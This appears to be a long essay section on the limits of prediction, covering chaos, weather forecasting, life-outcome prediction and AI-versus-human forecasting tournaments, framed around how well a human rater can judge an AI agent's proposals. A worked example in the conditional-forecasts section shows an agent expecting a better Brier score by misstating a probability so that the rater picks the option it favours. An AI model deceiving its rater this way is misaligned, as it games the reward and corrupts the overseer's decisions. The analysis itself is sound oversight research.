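Agents can also correct their course. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather even though it is chaotic, for example by seeding clouds, but they have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainty builds up. In the simplified pinball game, a player who could nudge the ball before each bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. An error of less than 4 mm would be small enough, since it grows to at most 2 cm if the ball hits the disk squarely. The rater's camera already meets that requirement because it measures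 to a tenth of a millimeter, so atomic precision would no longer give the agent a useful advantage.

Steering gives the agent a different advantage. Chaos doesn't limit the agent's knowledge of its own plan, because the agent is predicting a result it will bring about itself. A rater who approves the first nudge is in effect rating all the later nudges too, and these depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. If the system allows pauses, the rater can partly solve this problem by approving one nudge at a time and looking again before the next.

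A third option is to predict statistics instead of particular events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next June, but the city's weather records give a good estimate of the chance. Heninger and Johnson say that people already have sophisticated methods for predicting the statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could do this better.

They also describe where this fails. In some systems, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. Other systems can settle into one of several quite different patterns of behavior, depending on how they start. For example, small early differences could lead an online shop to dominate its market or go bankrupt, and an average over similar shops would describe neither outcome. People might have missed some regularities, but Heninger and Johnson argue that not even a superintelligence could recover most of the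 information that chaos has made unpredictable.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first drafted in 2016, takes up the same dispute. Sotala is replying in part to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that beyond a certain time frame uncertainty dominates and more computation doesn't help. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but argues that this doesn't mean people are anywhere near them.

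Sotala thinks people may be well short of the limits because the size of the birth canal, the brain's demand for energy and the speed of signals in neurons all constrain human intelligence. He sees no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop helping at exactly the level those constraints allow. He concludes that no AI could make a plan that covers every contingency, but that an AI could still outperform people by adapting as events unfold, as a good player does in most games.

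How predictable a field is can also depend on who is predicting. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who call a field "high-validity" if it has stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. They rate the validity of medicine and firefighting as fairly high and that of predicting individual stock prices as near zero. Weather forecasting relied largely on guesswork until meteorological theory gave forecasters cues they could use. A field that seems unpredictable to people today might therefore have cues that a stronger agent could find.

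Sotala's argument makes it plausible that agents have room to improve, but he doesn't estimate how much. An estimate requires looking at fields where researchers have tried to measure how much anyone can predict.

### How predictable is the weather?

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit Edward Lorenz, who named the butterfly effect. Charney's group had found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and they extrapolated the limit from that rate.

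Later estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that starting forecasts with a tenth of today's error would extend useful skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers run a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states. The difference between the two runs stops growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

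Forecasts have improved for decades, and Heninger and Johnson observe that the improvement looks roughly linear. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder, which is about what the horizon formula predicts.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than that formula implies. Under the formula, a forecast can reach as far ahead as you like if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 Lorenz described a different pattern, in which very small disturbances, such as those inside a single cloud, grow much faster than large ones and then disturb the larger patterns around them. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first reduction added four days and the second two, with each later gain half the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight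 days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth.

#### AI forecasts

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. A typical model takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and feeds its own output back in to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note in their introduction that these models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill and need far less computation.

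Experts, including Lorenz, had doubted that weather could be forecast from past data alone, and one estimate held that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that such estimates assumed forecasters would search the records for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Neural networks learn more general relationships and can apply what they learn in one region to another, so the estimated limit applied to the search method rather than to all forecasting from past data. Anyone who argues today that no agent could foresee some consequence risks making the same mistake of treating one method's limit as a limit on every method.

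AI models haven't clearly broken the two-week limit in real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit in hindsight, using a small version of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They ran the model forward from a reanalysis of the atmosphere at a given moment and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. They started with a two-day forecast and gradually extended it.

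They repeated the procedure for two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. After ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than without the changes, and the reduction was at least 77% in every case. They also optimized 61 of the forecasts over a longer window of 32 days. Forecasts are commonly considered useful if their predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. For pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, these forecasts met that standard for 27.5 days, and some detectable skill remained at 33 days.

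Vonich and Hakim needed to know the next month's weather to find the right starting states, and they say they have no way of finding them in real time. They showed that, for each date they tried, there was a starting state from which this model would follow the real atmosphere for about a month. Their changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in reconstructions of the atmosphere's state. That suggests that part of today's limit comes from imperfect data about the present, but it doesn't show that anyone could collect good enough data.

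Some of the improvement also came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the optimized input, which put it at a slight disadvantage. But if the changes had only corrected errors in the data, more of the benefit would probably have carried over.

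#### The missing butterfly

A deeper problem with using these models to find the atmosphere's limits is that they don't fully reproduce how tiny errors grow. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect, and in a 2026 follow-up they found the same in AI models of quite different designs. Such models are chaotic, since nearby starting states do drift apart, but they lack the burst of very fast growth that tiny errors show in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that predict a range of outcomes and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models struggled to capture the fast early growth of very small errors.

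Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this explanation on Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, which links 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

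The team then found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much more like they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also feeds its output back in 24 times as often as the 24-hour version, so its mistakes can build up more. The toy system is therefore cleaner evidence of the trade-off.

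Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the AI models forecast well partly because they ignore fine detail. The models learn how small processes affect large ones on average, which avoids the errors that come with tracking each small process. At least for large weather patterns, leaving out fine detail helped more than simulating it, which counts against the common view that a more capable agent predicts better by simulating more of the world.

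The two-week limit on weather forecasts remains in dispute. A critic can object that Vonich and Hakim got a month of skill from a model that lacks the process thought to impose the limit. They answer that their optimized forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not just another run of the same model, so large weather patterns may be less sensitive to small disturbances than meteorologists believed. That is possible, but they chose each starting state knowing the weather that followed. A skillful month-ahead forecast that used only what people knew on the first day would settle the question.

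### Life outcomes and online cascades

The consequences that raters have to judge mostly involve people, and human behavior has no equivalent of the equations of motion. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers had data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. They invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and withheld some of the answers to score the entries.

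The best entries from the 160 teams explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable model that the organizers had built as a benchmark did almost as well. The teams used many different techniques, yet they tended to make large errors about the same families.

Because so many teams failed in the same way, the data are a more likely cause of the limit on accuracy than any one method. A survey with thousands of questions can still miss what mattered most for a particular child, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact.

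Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They split prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because an algorithm has a limited number of examples, and it shrinks with more families or a better algorithm. The rest is irreducible for anyone who has only the survey's variables. It includes events after the survey and facts that the survey measured badly or never asked about.

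A more capable agent with the same survey data could therefore remove only the learning error. It would need something like the family's bank records to predict an eviction that none of the 160 teams could have foreseen.

Data are much more plentiful for information cascades, which form when people pass on a message to others, who pass it on in turn. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how large cascades on Twitter would become, using a very large set of posts and information about their content and authors. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in size.

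To find out how much of the remainder anyone could have predicted, Martin and colleagues simulated messages spreading through an artificial network where they knew everything about the process. Predictions could be very good if all the messages were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. The best achievable accuracy dropped sharply once the messages differed in appeal or the forecaster's estimate of their appeal was slightly off. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy was not far from what their model had achieved on Twitter.

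The limit on predicting how far a message will spread seems to come largely from the world itself, since the same message could spread widely or die out depending on who sees it first. But the limit found in the simulation depends on how the simulated people behave and on the forecast being made before anyone has shared the message. An agent that watches the first hour after posting has new information, as does a rater who waits an hour before scoring the post.

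## What forecasting tournaments show

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for the same questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. The scores show who predicts better, which is what the foresight gap measures, whereas researchers used the life-outcome and Twitter data to find out how much anyone could predict. Since 2024, two tournament series have compared several generations of AI with skilled human forecasters. These series come closest to tracking the unaided gap over time, although some of the people probably used AI in their research.

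### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that issues 500 new yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the benchmark's design and its results up to October 2025.

Half the questions are "dataset questions", which software builds from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", taken from sites where people forecast events or bet on them. One example is whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030. The human answers come from members of the public and superforecasters, people with a sustained record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters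 took part in July 2024.

Newer models answer different questions from the ones people answered in 2024, so comparing plain Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from how inaccurate the market's probability was. For dataset questions, it treats each score as the sum of one term for the question and one for the forecaster, and estimates all the terms together.

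This method can compare forecasters who never answered the same questions. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and an old model scored 0.10. On a later set, the same old model scores 0.15 and a new one scores 0.14. The old model hasn't changed, so the later set must be harder by 0.05, and the new model would have scored about 0.09 on the 2024 questions, 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. The estimate depends on the old model's answers to both sets, and becomes less reliable as more intermediate models are needed to link the sets.

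On this adjusted scale, superforecasters scored 0.081. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, the best of any model in October 2025. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.02, about the same as the gap between a perfect forecaster and one who misjudges every probability by 14 percentage points.

Between October 2024 and October 2025, the median public forecast fell from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd. Ranks exaggerate the change somewhat, because a company that enters several similar models pushes everyone below them down several places. Still, by October 2025 several models were predicting better than the public, though none matched the superforecasters.

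Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems likely reached parity early in that range. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A modest lead for either side could also produce these results, so they don't show that the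 two are equal.

By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market result more informative, because forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and calculating base rates, while market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

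Some of the catching up probably came from better information. The models in the October 2025 results had basic prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models. The earlier comparison therefore understated how well models could forecast with the kind of information people have. The rise to parity also doesn't show how much any single model's reasoning improved.

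### Six seasons of bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series now called FutureEval, in which developers enter AI forecasting bots. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions. Metaculus selects the Pros for their track records and clear explanations. It collects new human forecasts each season, so comparing bots with humans doesn't require extrapolating from 2024.

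In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the Pros forecast 99 of these. The questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that were lucky there. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

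Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}.$$

Here each p is the probability the team gave to what happened. If the bots gave an event 60%, the Pros gave it 70% and it occurred, the bots score −15.4. If it didn't occur, the comparison is between 40% and 30%, and the bots score +28.8. Zero means the teams did equally well. The score is the difference between two logarithmic scores, which are proper, like the Brier score, but penalize overconfidence more heavily. If one team gave 1% to something that happened and the other gave 10%, the first team loses by 230 points on that question, while their Brier scores differ by only 0.17.

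*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season to the five that Metaculus had already analyzed. The table's last column converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
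| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) | 0.3% lower |

If Metaculus could repeat a season many times with new but similar questions, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true average. The Pros clearly won in the three seasons whose intervals lie entirely below zero. In the other three, including both 2026 seasons, the data don't show which team was better.

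The bots' scores showed no improvement over the first four seasons, although language models got much better during that year. Metaculus suggests that the true score might have been about −15 throughout. The bots' score then rose by nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the intervals for those two seasons don't overlap. The further gain in summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784), so the table doesn't show whether the bots are still gaining on the Pros or have levelled off.

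The spring interval was narrower because the spread of scores from one question to the next fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to about 18, with almost the same number of questions. The two teams had drawn level on average, and their forecasts had also become much more similar. That would make sense if both were finding most of the same evidence.

Even in spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. According to Metaculus, nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, though with so many entrants, luck can easily put someone in the wrong rank. In summer, four Pros outscored every individual bot.

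These results also come from the best bots rather than typical ones. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08 against the Pros. The best bots also use specialized software around a language model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that this software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. An agent that maintains an online shop might therefore forecast worse than the tournament's leaders, even if it runs on the same model.

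That estimate also helps explain why specialized bots drew level with Metaculus's Pros sooner than an earlier projection seemed to suggest. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would surpass the Pros by mid-2027, based on models with a standard prompt. Subtracting nine months for specialized bots gives roughly autumn 2026, close to when they drew level.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

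On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the spring Cup, the best AI had come third.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros, though its result is more dramatic. Hundreds of people enter, but most don't answer many of the questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd among 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

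Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results" rather than results from stringent head-to-head competitions. The essay nonetheless concludes that AI is now close to human performance, explaining that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

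Much of this advantage comes from patience and reading speed, so a rater given the research results would share that part of it. The author still sees AI systems misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make, though people make the same mistakes.

### An old baseline and a crowded field

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters in that round also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company says research from the Good Judgment Project shows that teams consistently outperform individuals.

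Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound for ForecastBench, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that the results of a round like the last one would become outdated in the same way, and would prefer a contest with continuous updating and questions from real decision makers.

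FutureEval already addresses much of this objection, because its Pros make new forecasts each season, see each other's answers and can discuss them. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had led "by a large margin" in every competition. That was a fair reply until the spring and summer results of 2026. The best AI systems now perform close to the best people in two series with different people, questions and scoring rules.

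With so many AI entries, first place on ForecastBench or in the Cup tends to overstate the winner's ability. If 100 equally good systems enter a tournament, the leader's score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors better than its ability warrants, for the same reason that a rater tends to overrate the best of 100 proposals. This bias can't explain the result for FutureEval's bot team, which qualified on one set of questions and faced the Pros on another.

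Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Such questions suit a system that can look up many records. In spring 2026, FutureEval's bots did best on numeric questions (+3.47) and worst on multiple-choice ones (−5.02), but there were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the difference.

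### The market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price of a contract works as a probability. Models on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard receive the market forecast along with each market question, and in October 2025 several of them were copying it. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the forecasts in its prompt. It repeated the market forecast exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the market was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues point out that copying works well because markets are accurate, but reveals little about the model's own ability.

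Beating the market price is a tougher test. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. That price is typically ten days old by the deadline, so a system with web access might do better just by looking up the current one.

The result doesn't rule out an edge for some systems. If all 527 forecasters were only as accurate as the price, about 26 would still beat it by luck on a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Testing that many forecasters therefore requires a stricter threshold, which a small real advantage may not meet.

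Some developers have made money by betting against market prices. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of the developers of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. These results suggest that some prices are beatable, but we don't hear about the traders who lost their money. Profits also depend on speed and the size of the bets, not only on accuracy.

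Good Judgment describes another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. However, that difference improves the Brier score for a single decision by less than 0.01, and a forecaster who says 100% risks an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

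An AI's failure to beat the market matters less to a rater than its dependence on market prices. A market price combines many people's judgement, so a system that only matched it would still predict better than most raters. But there is no market on whether one shop's payment library will force a migration. If an agent's tournament score comes partly from market prices, it overstates how well the agent will predict the effects of its own proposals. ForecastBench's separate leaderboard for models without market forecasts or outside tools is better evidence of that ability. On that leaderboard's market questions, models were improving by 0.036 a year, faster than on the tournament leaderboard.

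### Skill measured in days

More accurate forecasters can also predict further ahead. In 2015, Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

An agent with a superforecaster's skill would have a lead of 240 days over an ordinary rater at that level of reliability. We can't tell from this one comparison how the lead changes with the horizon. If skill multiplies the horizon by five, the forced migration six months away is as hard for the superforecaster to foresee as an event 36 days away is for the rater. If skill instead adds a fixed 240 days, the superforecaster would foresee the migration about as well as the rater foresees tomorrow's events. That is hard to believe, so the lead is probably smaller at short horizons.

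The finding also concerns only the ability to distinguish events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can give higher probabilities to the events that happen and still set all the probabilities too high, which would worsen the Brier score.

The tournaments do not show that AI systems match superforecasters 300 days ahead. The questions in FutureEval's spring season all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes some questions about events a year or more away, but those take the longest to count towards a score, and the newest systems have the fewest of them. AI systems and superforecasters could therefore score equally in both series over a few months even if one group were far better at forecasting a few years ahead.

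Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that forecasting research concentrates on short horizons because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for results. It mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, which tested only people.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, the unaided gap should level off near zero for expert raters, at least on geopolitical questions.

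The prediction has held so far. FutureEval's Pros count as trained humans, and no bot team has beaten them in any of the six seasons. On ForecastBench, the leading systems' results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The Cup is the only apparent counterexample, but its winner beat an open field rather than a selected team.

Yet parity is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because we would see it both if AI had reached a limit that people had already reached and if AI were passing people as it improved. The head-to-head score rose from −20 to about zero in under a year, so two seasons near parity don't show that the rise has stopped. The scores also combine questions on geopolitics, sport, science and business, so the bots could be ahead on some topics and behind on others.

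Several more seasons with a lead near zero would favor Narayanan and Kapoor. They would be refuted if the whole interval stayed above zero on geopolitical questions for several seasons and the lead was large enough to be meaningful. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best people, rather than world events being too unpredictable for anyone to do much better.

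### Ordinary raters and experts

Even if the prediction is right, it is little reassurance about most raters, who are not superforecasters. The best AI systems had overtaken the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. So on general questions about world events, they already predict better than an ordinary unaided rater and about as well as an expert one.

AI systems improved by 0.016 a year on ForecastBench, so the gap between them and any rater who didn't improve grew at the same rate on the same questions. That rate can't last long, because a system that started at the superforecasters' score of 0.081 would predict everything perfectly in about five years, which is impossible if any of the uncertainty is irreducible. These data therefore support the premise that a better agent pulls further ahead of a fixed rater, but only over a few years, and the growth has to slow eventually.

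In a tournament, "ordinary" and "expert" also refer to skill at forecasting rather than knowledge of the subject. Superforecasters usually know no more about riots in the Philippines than other well-read people do. A shop's engineer may be mediocre at forecasting world events but know exactly how much the payment code depends on the old database. Neither tournament compares AI with people who have that kind of inside knowledge.

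### Events the forecaster doesn't cause

Neither the bot nor the Pro in a tournament controls the events they forecast, such as how many cars Tesla delivers. Tournament scores therefore don't reflect an agent's knowledge of its own plan, which could make the real gap larger than the measured one. Tournaments also reward accuracy rather than a rater's approval.

Tournaments also supply the questions, so they can show parity even if an agent would think of many consequences that its rater would miss.

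Two equally accurate forecasters can also both be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly seems to work poorly in this field. If the agent and its rater both rely on that method, the foresight gap can be zero for an action whose effects neither expects.

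The greatest difference is that judging an action requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone takes that action. The same essay reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

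A correct conditional forecast may not be enough either, because the rater needs to know how much the new library adds to the risk of a migration. Suppose shops tend to adopt the library when their old systems are already failing. A forecaster could accurately say that most adopters go through a migration within six months, although many of them would have had to migrate anyway. A tournament can't score the added risk directly, because each shop either adopts the library or doesn't, and no one sees what would have happened under the other choice.

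## Experiments on predicting what a particular action will do

A rater deciding on the payment library wants to know what will happen if the shop adopts it and what will happen if the shop keeps its old code. An ordinary forecast that the shop will face a migration also depends on a guess about which option the shop will choose. Such a forecast can make itself wrong, because a confident prediction of a migration may persuade the shop to reject the library. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting the outcome separately for each action removes this problem, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action.

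Scoring conditional forecasts is harder because only the chosen action's outcome can be observed. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action that might be chosen, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that will never be chosen. They prove that when a forecast influences what happens, ordinary proper scoring rules generally don't make honest forecasting the best strategy.

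Suppose the agent believes the library has a 60% chance of fixing a slow checkout and a patch to the old code has a 10% chance. The rater picks whichever option has the higher stated chance and rewards the agent for a low Brier score. If the agent is honest, the rater picks the library and the agent expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the agent gives the library 5%, the rater picks the patch and the agent expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent therefore expects a better score from lying, and the 5% forecast is never tested because the rater doesn't try the library. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same difficulty in markets where the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

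An agent may also want a particular proposal approved. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep forecasters honest when they have a stake in the decision, but ordinary approval ratings lack this safeguard.

Researchers mostly handle the missing outcome by using either cases where somebody has tried both options or randomized experiments, in which a control group shows roughly what would have happened without the intervention.

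### Which research idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of AI research ideas that researchers had already compared in experiments. A forecaster reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicts which one wins on more benchmarks. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

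Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52%, even with the same search tool. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but their scoring makes it hard to interpret. They showed the model each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so 52% could reflect some skill.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) predicted the results of 45 pairs in their own areas, with five people voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could plausibly be due to luck. Choosing the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but this overstates human accuracy because the team identified the best researchers from their results on the same 45 pairs.

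The main worry with testing on published results is leakage, since a model that has read a paper can recall the result instead of predicting it. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date. The team also tested the system on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, each of which researchers had spent about 103 hours implementing. It got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%). Leakage is least likely in this test, but the result is weak evidence that the system does better than chance.

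The system could also have learned shortcuts, such as preferring whichever idea sounds more sophisticated. The team used a language model to propose hundreds of surface features like this one and kept 289 for testing. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the feature favored the winning idea and 68.5% where it favored the losing one. So the system relies somewhat on surface features, but they don't explain most of its success.

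Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score from 52% to 77%, while the same training raised the weaker GPT-3.5's only from 45% to 54%. This fits the claim that more capable models predict consequences better, but GPT-3.5's training data also ended nearly three years earlier, in September 2021. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of training on more recent research.

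Greater general capability doesn't guarantee better predictions, however. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models fine-tuned on past results predicted at least as well as frontier models. The study covers only NLP and uses leaderboard records that may contain errors. Still, if a small model trained on outcomes can match the strongest general model, a stronger agent won't necessarily out-predict a rater who has the right specialized tool.

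### Experiments on people

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 actual effects and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, forecast the results of one large behavioral study. The correlation with the actual results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

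A forecaster whose predictions correlate highly with the actual effects ranks those effects in roughly the right order, but can still get their sizes wrong. For example, someone who predicts every effect to be twice its actual size gets a perfect correlation of 1. A rater weighing a benefit against a harm needs accurate sizes too.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt measured errors in the predicted size of effects and took more care to prevent leakage. She gave six models the public plans that researchers file before running a study. The models had no web access, and she scored them only on papers first released after their training cutoffs. She also excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for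 the papers she kept, but recognized some of the excluded ones.

The table covers 538 questions from 19 papers released since May 2026. Each error is the squared difference between the forecast and the measured effect, both expressed in standard deviations of the outcome. Vivalt subtracts an estimate of the noise from limited samples, which would make even a perfect forecast differ slightly from the measured effect. The last column compares each model's error with 0.0323, the error from always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

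| Model | Squared error | Lead over the imaginary rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0245 | 0.0078 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0162 | 0.0161 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0149 | 0.0174 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0148 | 0.0175 |
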